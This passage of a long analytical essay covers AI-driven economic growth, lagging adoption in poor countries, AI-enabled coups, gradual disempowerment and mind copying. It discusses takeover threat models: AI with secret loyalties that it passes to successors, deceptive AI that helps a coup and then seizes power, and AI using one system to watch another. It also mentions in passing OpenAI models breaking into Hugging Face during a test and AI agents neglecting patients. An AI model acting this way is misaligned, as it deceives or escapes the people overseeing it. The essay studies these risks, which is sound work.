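These models assume that AI will make economies grow much faster, which most economists doubt. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) acknowledges that mainstream estimates of the effect are tenths of a percentage point a year, but assumes a far larger one. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US output by only 0.9 to 1.6 percent in total over ten years, according to a table compiled by the Council of Economic Advisers. The table also lists estimates of 7 percent for the whole world over ten years, from Goldman Sachs, and 20 to 45 percent for the United States, from a study by Aldasoro and colleagues.

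Hanson's growth estimate is the highest. In a 2001 model, he found that the economy would grow by 45 percent a year if machines could do every human task. At that rate, output would be about 41 times as large after ten years. The other 45 percent figure is a much smaller gain, adding less than 4 percent a year when spread over ten years.

The estimates are so far apart mainly because of what they assume about the last tasks that people do. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, uses a standard model that shows why. Machines do a fraction f of all the tasks in the economy and people do the rest. Output is then:

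Y = (K/f)^f × (AL/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and A is how productive they are. If K doubles and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of 2^f, where f is the share of tasks that machines do. Doubling the machines therefore raises output by 32 percent when they do 40 percent of tasks, and by 87 percent when they do 90 percent. As long as people still do something necessary, the shortage of people limits how much extra machines can add, and growth slows.

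When f reaches 1, that shortage disappears and doubling the machines doubles output. The growth rate is the share of output that goes into new machines, times the yearly output per unit of machinery, minus the share of machinery that wears out each year. In a calculation by the economists Korinek and Suh, people invest 56 percent of output, each dollar of machinery produces 50 cents a year, and 10 percent of machinery wears out each year. This gives 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.18, or 18 percent growth a year.

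In their review of the theory, *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, but that automating research alone may not. AI has so far gone much further in research and software than in physical work, which makes its recent successes only weak evidence that explosive growth is near. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out modest, substantial and extreme paths up to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by then.

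The Council of Economic Advisers argues that the lowest estimates already look wrong, because investment in AI raised US output at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. But building a data centre adds to output even if the AI inside it never makes anyone more productive, so the doubters could still be right about the lasting effect. They mostly question whether machines will take over nearly all tasks, and say much less about what would happen if they did.

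Davidson's argument also depends on growth accelerating, because the leader would gain ground only while growth was still speeding up. If every country eventually settled at 18 percent a year, their shares of world output would stop changing.

### Countries that adopt AI late

Poor countries could fall far behind without anyone trying to outgrow them. Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes grants for the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that they get the same boost from AI as rich countries, only later. He compares this to a bicycle race in which the leader starts downhill and the distance to the riders thirty seconds behind soon grows much larger, even though the time gap stays the same.

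Coefficient Giving lists several reasons for the delay. Rich economies do more office work, which AI can automate first. Poor countries pay higher interest on loans for machines, and often lack reliable electricity and skilled managers. Low wages also make automation less profitable. If a robot costs $50,000 a year and replaces a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000, the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker earns $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000 by using the same robot.

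The delay depends on how quickly machines get cheaper. If the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is ten times as high in a poor country as in a rich one, and machine costs halve every three years, robots become worth buying there about ten years later. Latham-Proença uses this ten-year lag in his main scenario, and it roughly fits the history of earlier technologies. Poor countries got computers and mobile phones about six to eight years after rich ones, but took longer to use them intensively.

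In the main scenario, rich economies take 15 years to automate everything, and AI raises their growth from 2 percent to 18 percent a year. Poor countries follow ten years later. The gap stops widening after 25 years, when both have the full boost of 16 percentage points. By then, incomes in poor countries are lower than they would have been without the delay by a factor of:

e^(0.16 × 10) = 4.95

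The gap between rich and poor countries would widen a little less, about 4.4 times, because poor countries grow slightly faster to begin with. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table applies the same formula to shorter and longer delays, and to economies where machines take over only part of the work people do now.

| Share of human work automated | 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 20-year delay |
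|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times lower | 1.8 times lower | 3.1 times lower |
| 75% | 1.7 times lower | 2.7 times lower | 7.5 times lower |
| 100% | 2.2 times lower | 5.0 times lower | 24.5 times lower |

A ten-year delay in a half-automated world does less harm than a five-year delay in a fully automated one. Partial automation might also help poor countries in a way the model doesn't include. If AI did the office work and people still did the physical work, countries with many young workers could specialise in physical work.

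Even in the main scenario, poor countries become much richer than they are today. They fall behind only relative to rich countries, but nothing in the model closes the gap afterwards. Coefficient Giving describes four possible outcomes. Growth might stay high everywhere, leaving the gap unchanged. The boost might fade in rich countries first, letting poor countries catch up. Growth might keep accelerating and the gap might keep widening, as in Davidson's equation. Or poor countries might grow faster than rich ones and close the gap while both were still growing quickly.

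The model may overstate poor countries' prospects in one respect, because it assumes that they eventually automate as fully as rich ones. After earlier industrial revolutions, many never did. Those that caught up often began by selling goods made with cheap labour and investing the profits, and robots could close off that route by doing the same work for less.

### A second Great Divergence

Industrialisation is a clear historical case of a general technology driving countries apart. For centuries most economies grew at similarly slow rates. Then the industrialising countries sped up and the others did not, which historians call the Great Divergence. By Coefficient Giving's figures, Britain's output per person was roughly five times Mali's around 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. That ratio grew fivefold in two centuries, and in Latham-Proença's main scenario AI would cause nearly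 as large an increase in 25 years.

The Council of Economic Advisers considers whether AI will bring a second Great Divergence. It finds the United States ahead on most measures of investment, performance and adoption, followed by China and then the EU. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China. These figures exaggerate the American lead because they exclude government spending, and the Chinese government was expected to spend $56 billion on AI in 2025. The Council does not analyze AI that can do everything people do, so its findings reveal little about the explosive growth that Davidson's argument requires. It is also not a neutral judge of whether divergence would be bad, because it presents American dominance in AI as the government's goal.

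The Great Divergence is good evidence that the gains from a new technology can stay very unequal for a long time, but much weaker evidence that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Britain industrialised first but never produced more than a modest share of world output, and the United States, Germany and Japan copied its methods and caught up. For AI to let one country outgrow the rest, either growth would have to be too fast for others to copy the leader, or the leader would have to stop them from copying.

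National averages also don't show who inside a country is pulling ahead. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation would sharply reduce the share of income that goes to workers. Wages might still rise because total output would grow so fast, or they might fall. During the Industrial Revolution, the leading country needed its workers to run the machines. In a fully automated economy, people in the leading country who owned no machines could be as dependent on taxes and transfers as people anywhere else.

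## How control could pass to a few people, or away from everyone

People who live on transfers depend on whoever decides to pay them. Governments have practical reasons to treat their citizens well today because they need them to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices. If AI met all these needs, those reasons would disappear. Most people could then lose control in two ways. A small group could use AI to seize power, or people could lose influence step by step as AI replaced them, without anyone seizing power, a process researchers call gradual disempowerment.

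| | Seizure by a few | Gradual loss |
|---|---|---|
| What AI replaces | Soldiers, officials and AI researchers | Workers, officials and makers of culture |
| What changes | Leaders no longer need many people to cooperate | Companies and states no longer depend on people |
| How control passes | The leaders take it on purpose | Competition rewards whoever leaves more decisions to AI |
| Who loses control | Everyone outside the group | Possibly everyone, including owners and officials |

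### Rulers who need nobody

A dictator needs other people to collect taxes and use force, and those people can refuse, resign, warn the public or back a rival. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that this need for cooperation spreads power through every society, and that AI able to replace soldiers and officials would remove that need. A new ruler could also replace the people who had helped with the coup. Strikes would achieve little, because AI would do the strikers' work.

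Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three things that would make such a coup more likely. The first is AI that obeys one leader above all else. This could happen without a plot. If a government hurriedly built military robots and trained them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settled which comes first, the robots might carry out an illegal order. The second is secret loyalty, where AI seems to serve the public but works for one person. If such systems helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. The third is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials have far more capable AI than anyone who might oppose them.

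In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson said that a company leader who diverted 1 percent of the firm's computing power might have the equivalent of a million clever people planning to seize power. One percent of OpenAI's estimated 25 million AI workers would be 250,000, still more planners than any conspirator has ever had, although copies of the same model may keep producing the same ideas.

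Coups are common enough to take seriously. Davidson counts more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the 20th century, though hardly any took place in mature democracies. Some succeeded with only a few battalions because the rest of the army did not intervene. A group with AI might therefore not have to defeat a whole army. But the other units stayed out because their officers chose to, and different officers might choose to fight.

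Davidson and his colleagues wrote in April 2025 that all three dangers required AI far beyond what existed then. AI has since improved enormously at software and mathematics, but the first two dangers also require armies and governments to put AI in positions of trust. As long as an army needs human soldiers, those soldiers can refuse orders. Exclusive access could come sooner, since it only requires a company or government to keep its best model to itself.

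Nearly everyone outside the ruling group would lose control in a successful coup, though the coup would not disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense.

### Small forces that conquered large societies

Small groups with better technology have sometimes overpowered much larger ones. Davidson's examples include the longbow, which helped a small English army beat the French at Agincourt in 1415. Agincourt is weak evidence that a small group could seize a country, since the English had lost nearly all of France by 1453.

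The Spanish conquests in the Americas come closer. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa. In the 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that fairly modest advantages in technology and experience let such men take over regions with far more people and wealth than they had. If he is right, an AI, or a group that commanded one, might not need to be vastly more capable than everyone else to take over.

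Historians argue that the few hundred Spaniards credited with beating an empire had a great deal of help. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) stresses how much the conquerors owed to local allies. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities fought beside Cortés, for reasons of their own. The Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men, and he took the city only after smallpox had swept through it. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother, and the last Inca stronghold still held out until 1572. Many other expeditions failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and four of them survived.

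These objections weaken the analogy with an AI coup, because the conquerors depended on the kind of cooperation that AI is supposed to make unnecessary. They also point to a different danger. The Tlaxcalans used the Spaniards to defeat an old enemy and became subjects of the Spanish king. Rival countries or companies could make a similar mistake if each gave AI more power to beat the others.

### Concentration without a coup

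A few people could also gain power without using force. Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* that large projects have always needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Whoever runs such an organisation has to persuade its workers that their work is at least acceptable, but the leaders of an AI workforce would have nobody to persuade.

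Hadshar describes three processes that could feed one another. People could use AI to take over an institution, as in a coup. A company or country could become so rich that governments had to do what it wanted, perhaps by outgrowing the rest of the world. And most people could lose the ability to understand what was happening, because AI progress was fast and secret, or because the AI advisers they relied on were biased towards the companies that made them. Wealth buys political influence, political power makes it easier to control information, and people who don't understand what is happening are less able to resist a concentration of wealth or power.

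She illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which automates its own research in 2029. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives, and Apex supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president tries to block a merger that would give Apex most of the country's AI computing, the council's economic models predict disaster and the president gives up. By 2035 the executives could openly seize the council, but they don't need to, because their AI already shapes all the council's decisions.

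The story shows how the processes could combine, but it isn't evidence that they will. Hadshar says that experts disagree about which of the three matters most, that a group that seized one government still wouldn't control the rest of the world, and that confusion alone probably wouldn't be enough. She also gives reasons why power might stay spread out. AI might not speed up AI research much, which would let rivals keep pace. Competing companies might sell good AI to everyone. Most people with power would also lose if one small group took over, so they have a strong reason to stop it if they notice in time.

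### Loss without anyone taking over

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control even if no person or AI ever tried to take it. In their view, the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always held.

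**The economy.** Companies make what customers will pay for, and most customers get their money from work. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of output. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages and with them much of their influence over what companies make. Competition would also push companies to remove people from decisions, because a firm that had people check every decision would be slower than one that didn't. Schools and employers might stop training people for a job years before AI could do it, which would speed up the shift to AI.

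**Culture.** Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them. Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear too, which limited how harmful a belief could become. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss things could keep such a belief going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and mostly harmless example. In 2023, Microsoft's chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody character called Sydney. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing became training data, and it is now easy to get quite different models to behave the same way.

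Governments funded by oil revenue tend to depend less on their citizens' taxes, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite instead. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could become similarly indifferent to voters. If it also replaced its police, soldiers and officials with AI, they would not refuse to fire on a crowd or quietly decline to enforce a cruel law, as people sometimes do.

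Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of influence. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which now have more ways to make and share their art but little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs because AI outbids them for land and energy, or because nobody maintains the supply chains they depend on.

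Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the three systems would correct one another. If people lost their wages, for example, the state could tax AI and pay everyone an income, but this would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them, so it would gain power over them just as it lost its own reasons to serve them. Companies could meanwhile spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

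But these links can carry good influences as well as bad. All three systems work tolerably well for people now, and a state that works well can restrain an industry, as many states eventually did with tobacco. The argument therefore depends on AI weakening all three at about the same time. That is plausible if AI can replace people at nearly everything, but much less plausible if it replaces office workers long before soldiers and legislators.

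### Whether owning capital would protect people

People might keep control even without jobs, because they own the machines. Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that human wages may vanish, but argues that if AI earns no wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. They could also have AI invest for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between easily copied workers might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that.

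The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that ownership would be enough to keep people in power, because it was not enough for the landowning aristocracy. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new factories and railways needed enormous investment, so they seemed well placed to stay in power. Within one or two centuries they had little influence, even in countries where nobody overthrew them.

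Millidge argues that the most valuable capital changed from farmland to factories, and landowners were slow to make the switch. They couldn't buy a share of everything, because much of the growth came from new firms that needed little outside money. Landlords knew what a field was worth to a farmer but not to a factory owner, so they charged too little and the factory owner kept the difference. He expects AI systems to keep some of the gains they produce in the same way, reinvest them, and own a growing share of the economy.

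A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of this leak. Suppose people own all capital at first, and the economy doubles several times. During each doubling, a fraction of the gains on human capital leaks to AI systems, which keep everything they earn. After n doublings, the human share is:

(1 − leak/2)^n

The table shows the result after ten doublings, when the whole economy is 1,024 times as large.

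| Gains that leak to AI | Human share of capital | Growth in what people own |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

Millidge considers it essentially impossible for the original owners to keep control unless they capture all the gains. He is right in the very long run, but if only 1 percent of the gains leak, the human share would take about 138 doublings to fall by half, which is probably more growth than the physical universe allows. If 50 percent leak, the share would fall by more than half in three doublings. He thinks the original owners of capital have usually captured less than half of the gains, so the bottom row may be closer to the truth. People in that row still own 58 times as much as before, and Millidge likewise expects living standards to rise while human power declines.

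The historical comparison is imperfect because the aristocrats lost their position to other people, who could own factories, while an AI can build up a fortune only if the law, or at least common practice, lets it own things. Davidson sees no reason for competition to bring this about, since an owner can let an AI make money without supervision and still keep the profit. If AI can't own capital, the wealth that existing owners lose goes to company founders and other humans. Humanity as a whole then keeps its influence, though most people may still lose theirs.

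Millidge's last reason is harder to answer, because it applies even if people own everything. Shareholders already have little control over their companies' managers, who know far more about the business. If AI ran companies at speeds and in ways that no investor could follow, people might legally own them without controlling them.

### What the economists say

Economists have mostly asked which people would own the capital. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that capital has so far been of limited use without workers. A third hammer does little for someone with two hands, so as rich people accumulated more capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Robots that needed no workers would remove this limit. Without high taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when such robots arrived, or to their heirs, especially those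 who saved most.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Much of what poorer Americans own is housing, which contributes nothing to making robots or computers. Trammell and Patel think the coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

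So if ownership protects anyone, it protects a minority. Trammell and Patel still think democracy could survive, because people no longer needed for production may still be able to cause enough disruption that others have to listen to them. They compare this to exercise, which people once got from their work and now have to get at the gym. The comparison is optimistic, since most people who stopped doing physical work did not start going to the gym. A state with AI police might also be hard to disrupt.

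Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that workers' share of income will fall to zero. That would happen only if people had no advantage left at any task, or if capital kept growing faster than labour forever. But new machines would make older ones obsolete, and investors would stop adding capital once the returns no longer made up for this loss and for the wait. Capital's share might then settle at 60 or 70 percent instead of 100.

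If Albrecht is right, strikes and taxes on wages would still matter, and both routes to losing control would be much harder to complete. But the workers' share of income is an average, and in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell notes that it could stay well above zero just because a few top entertainers earn a great deal, which would leave everyone else with no bargaining power.

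In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit (2026) objects that economists on both sides take property rights for granted. Owning something often means that a state or company records the owner's name in a database, and many governments in history have deleted such records. In their models, the economists also assume that people know what they want. Parents can easily change what a five-year-old wants, and AI might be able to do the same to adults, so an owner could keep all the money and still spend it as the AI preferred.

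AI systems might respect human property out of self-interest. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi argues that AI systems with property would not want to take people's, because doing so could damage the capital markets they used themselves. This would protect people even if they lived entirely on their investments and did no useful work. But governments have often robbed one group while protecting the property of others, and AI systems could probably tell human owners from AI ones.

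### How one route can turn into the other

Gradual loss of control could make it easier for a few people to seize power. Once a country no longer needs its citizens to work or fight, they can't do much to stop a coup. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes a similar point, that AI able to replace workers would give society less reason to care about people and make those already in power harder to remove. This could happen legally, if the rich and powerful simply let markets run until nobody else has any influence.

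Davidson thinks most gradual scenarios would end with a few dozen leaders of the main AI companies and countries making the most important decisions. If their AI was honest, it would warn them that they were about to lose control, and a group that small should be able to agree to stop it. He guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what its makers want are each about ten times as likely as humanity as a whole losing control of AI that does.

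Defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* answer that rulers can keep their formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name. Medieval kings could spend much of their revenue as they liked, but the present king has almost no say in how the money is spent. An AI that served the government as an institution could likewise leave ministers and presidents merely signing what it gave them. Critics reply that English kings lost much of their power by force. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688 after an invasion and the desertion of much of his army. Later kings gave up what remained partly because they knew what could happen if they refused. The monarchy is therefore better evidence that rulers can lose power to rivals who threaten them than that they can lose it to obedient servants.

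Davidson also tries to make the best case against his own view. In his scenario, about 20 companies compete to sell AI that is slightly unfaithful to its users but doesn't seek power. People who let AI make more of their decisions get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify relying on it. If an AI spends resources on something that looks pointless, they assume they are in no position to judge. Those who object use AI less and fall behind. Davidson finds this possible but is not convinced, in part because the AI would have to stay moderately unfaithful for years. If it were more faithful, millions of copies could help people correct its faults. A less faithful AI might try to take power outright.

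A ruling group could lose control more easily after a coup. Someone who replaces soldiers, officials and researchers with AI also removes the people who might have noticed the AI deceiving everyone. Forethought warns that a coup using deceptive AI could succeed for a time, until the AI seized power for itself. A comment in LessWrong's discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that the plotters would have to trust the AI to take over a country while they had few people to keep it in check. They could use one AI system to watch another, but at least one would have to be trustworthy.

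This makes a seizure of power by a few people less stable than it looks, because they could take control of everyone else and then lose it to their AI. Hadshar notes that people who fear their AI might turn on them may also be less willing to use it to seize power.

### The case that neither will happen

Both routes rest on the assumption that AI will replace people throughout the economy and the state. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reject this in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread only as fast as organisations, laws and habits change, and most slowly where mistakes can kill people.

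They also expect people to stay in charge. When machines took over heavy lifting, workers moved to operating the machines, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that more and more jobs will consist of directing and checking AI. Companies would have to show that a system was reliable at minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. Competition can also reward caution. Waymo, a cautious maker of self-driving cars, did better than Cruise, which lost its permit to carry passengers without a driver in California after an accident in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor list the concentration of power among the ordinary harms of AI, together with inequality and the decline of democracy, and think that societies should fight it with methods they already know.

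Events since April 2025 have counted against their view of AI's abilities and partly supported their view of its use. METR's time horizon for leading models has risen from under two hours to as much as 27, and AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But the models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, and people still choose the goals of AI research. The break-in at Hugging Face counts against relying on ordinary security measures, since OpenAI's failed during a test it had set up.

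Resistance could also slow AI down. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that stories of gradual disempowerment include many processes that make things worse and none that counteract them. People in these stories slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which would be unusual in history. He expects protest, political conflict and sudden changes of direction. He also suggests that the fear of a singularity could disrupt society before any singularity arrived, much as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. He calls this disruption a "social singularity".

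This is a fair criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment*, but opposition works best while people still have something to withhold. Workers, for example, can strike against automation only until it has replaced them. Conflict might also help those who want to seize power, since governments often take on emergency powers in a crisis and may keep them.

Slow adoption protects people better against a gradual loss of control than against a seizure of power. Gradual loss requires AI to spread through millions of companies, offices and homes, where habits and regulations can delay it for decades. A small group with exclusive access needs it to work in only one place. An AI company can use a new model for its own research the day it is ready, without waiting for hospitals, courts or voters to get used to it. The group would still have to deal with an army and a civil service made up of people, but only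 for as long as governments choose to keep people in those jobs.

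## Whether some people could keep pace by enhancing or copying their minds

Some writers expect a few people to keep up with the machines by enhancing their brains or copying their minds into computers. This would be the most literal kind of individual singularity, because the machines would overtake everyone except those people. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, distinguishes it from the singularity in which software becomes superintelligent. He says writers usually describe the software version as a threat to human existence and the human version as a triumph over disease and ageing, and that confusing the two has muddled the debate. Even in the human version, though, only the people who got the technology would overcome disease and ageing.

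### Amplified people

Vinge called enhancing human minds "intelligence amplification" and thought it was probably a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI. He argued that the hardest problems in building a mind were already solved in humans, so engineers would only have to improve on the minds people have. He assumed that AI researchers would first have to understand what people are and then reproduce all of it in machines. He counted every improvement in how people find and share information as a small step toward amplification. He wrote that even in 1993, someone with a PhD and a good computer could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

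Vinge seems to have been wrong about which route was easier. Developers of language models did not have to understand the human mind, because they could train their models on what people had written.

One of his suggestions was to let teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Organisers tried this within a few years, and in 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also used computers. The amateurs were better at working with the machines, so amplification put them ahead of stronger players. But chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds very little. Mathematicians who work with AI, as Alpöge did on the Riemann hypothesis, may likewise find that the partnership helps for only a few years.

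Vinge once hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI, since people would take part in it, but he gave up this hope. He thought a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human, because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly. At best, he hoped the successors would treat the "stay-behinds" well, perhaps even letting them feel like the masters.

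Others expect people to merge with machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that implants would gradually take over more of the brain's work. Vance writes in *The Merge* that Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, also thinks humans and machines will become one. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), Chalmers doubts that people could match the machines while keeping a biological brain. People would probably have to replace it piece by piece, or scan it and run the result on a computer.

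### A world of copies

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most detailed account of what such scans might lead to. It describes brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer models that copy the signals in a particular person's brain closely enough to have the same skills and habits. An employer could train one em for a job and then make a million copies. Hanson expects only a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand, to supply the scans, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. Each of them might have billions of copies. At most about one living person in eight million would then be emulated.

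A small advantage in ability could determine whose copies become the most numerous. Today, a programmer who is 10 percent better than a colleague may earn somewhat more, but can still do only one job at a time. Suppose employers could copy both programmers and run each copy on the same kind of computer, initially rented for $40 a day. A copy of the better programmer does $110 worth of work a day, and a copy of the other does $100 worth. Both are profitable, so employers make more copies, and the demand for computers pushes up the rent.

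| Daily rent for a computer | Profit from the better programmer's copy | Profit from the other's copy |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $70 | $60 |
| $100 | $10 | $0 |
| $105 | $5 | A loss of $5 |

At a rent of $105, employers stop running the weaker programmer's copies and keep adding copies of the better one, who ends up with the whole market because of a 10 percent advantage. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes the same process and adds that so many copies would drive down wages. The weaker programmer's copies might survive if they were better at some other job or owned their computers. Hanson expects about a thousand groups of copies to take most of the wages, rather than one person winning everything.

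The copies might not gain much from outcompeting biological humans. Hanson expects competition to push their pay down to between one and four times the cost of running them, so most would be poor and work nearly all the time. Biological humans couldn't compete for the jobs, but those who owned property could live comfortably on the returns, and much of the gain would go to them even though they had not kept pace. Gizmodo quotes Hanson's warning that "to survive, most humans would need assets other than their ability to work".

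It is also unclear whether people would survive being copied. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly more than a third thought the person would survive, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. Someone who tried to keep pace this way might therefore die and be replaced by a different person with the same memories.

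Critics disagree with Hanson about who would be in charge. One writer on Econlib (2016) asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy humble workaholics who are content to serve. If they did, biological humans might well stay in control. If the copies were more like ordinary people, the writer warns, their speed would make conflict very likely. Hanson's typical em runs a thousand times faster than a human, so 25 years of its life take about nine days. If each such generation had a 1 percent chance of going to war with humans, the chance of war within two and a half calendar years would be 63 percent.

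### Copies that would die for the group

Shulman expects the most successful copies to be those willing to die for one another, and he calls a group of such copies a superorganism. A superorganism could save a worker's mind at a moment of perfect concentration, start a fresh copy for every short task and delete the copy afterwards, which might multiply output several times. It could also teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep those that learned best and delete the rest. Copies that cared about their own survival would try to escape rather than be deleted.

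Such a group could also trust its members unusually well, because it could test one saved mind exhaustively and then replace each working copy with a fresh one before experience changed the copy's loyalties. Shulman imagines a government with enough copies to have a different one watch each of the other residents. It could use them to enforce a liberal constitution, or to create what he calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

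Deterrence might fail as well. In Shulman's example, a country can destroy its rival in a surprise attack but would lose 90 percent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism could accept it and replace the dead from saved copies once it had built new computers. Yet Shulman thinks two superorganisms could keep a treaty more easily than two ordinary countries, because each could send copies to inspect the other and then reset the inspectors' memories so that they took no military secrets home.

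Hanson doubts that loyalty among copies would matter so much, because a group also needs specialists with different skills. The usual reply is that copies of one brilliant person could specialise, each spending a few months learning a different field.

AI developers already do much of this with language models. They save a model, run as many copies as they can afford, test variants and discard the ones that do worse. The AI teams that neglected their sepsis patients show that identical copies don't automatically pursue a common goal, so Shulman's perfectly loyal groups are still hypothetical. But copying already has economic advantages, and so far they go to the companies that own the models, which didn't need to scan anyone to get them.

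### A global brain

Humanity might instead go through the singularity together. Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, expects people, computers and the internet to form a single thinking system, the "global brain". In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007), he compares it to an ant colony. Ants that find food leave a scent trail, other ants follow and reinforce the strongest trails, and the colony finds good routes that no ant planned. Similarly, when people link to a useful web page, search engines rank it higher and more people find it. Strangers also write Wikipedia together by correcting each other's sentences, without ever speaking to one another.

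Heylighen expects the internet to get better at learning from such traces until it guides what people do. He compares this change to the evolution of single cells into larger organisms. In *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* (2013), he argues that superhuman intelligence will therefore belong to all people and their machines together rather than to one AI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel also expects a global brain to become superintelligent before any single AI does. He adds that a "machine takeover" would feel quite different if people were slowly becoming the machines.

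On this view, machines could not overtake humanity as a whole, because humanity would be part of any system that did so. The question would then be how much say people had in that system and whether it could function without them.

Belonging to a powerful system doesn't guarantee influence over it. The economist Glen Weyl says in Harvard's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) that religions, governments and companies already display superintelligence. If so, medieval serfs belonged to a superintelligence and had very little control over their lives. Heylighen's comparison with cells is not reassuring either, since a body constantly kills its own cells. He also writes that as a shared network of trails matures, "the influence of individual agents on the medium tends to decrease" while the network's influence on them grows. He is describing better cooperation, but the process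 closely resembles gradual disempowerment. Vinge warned that software for running groups, if people used it in politics, would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules".

Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, describe society as a network of people, machines and mixtures of the two, and think its character depends much more on how the members interact than on what they are. If so, AI agents could replace the people one at a time while the network went on working as before. The network would end up with no humans in it, even though machines had never overtaken it.

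Heylighen would reply that the system needs people to give it purposes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that living things have goals because they must constantly keep themselves alive, whereas language models get their goals from their users and so have no drive of their own to dominate anyone. This may be right about drives, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test that people had set them, so a model can evidently do something its owners never wanted without a drive of its own. If users supply the goals, most of those goals will come from the users with the most computing power.

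### What brain implants can do

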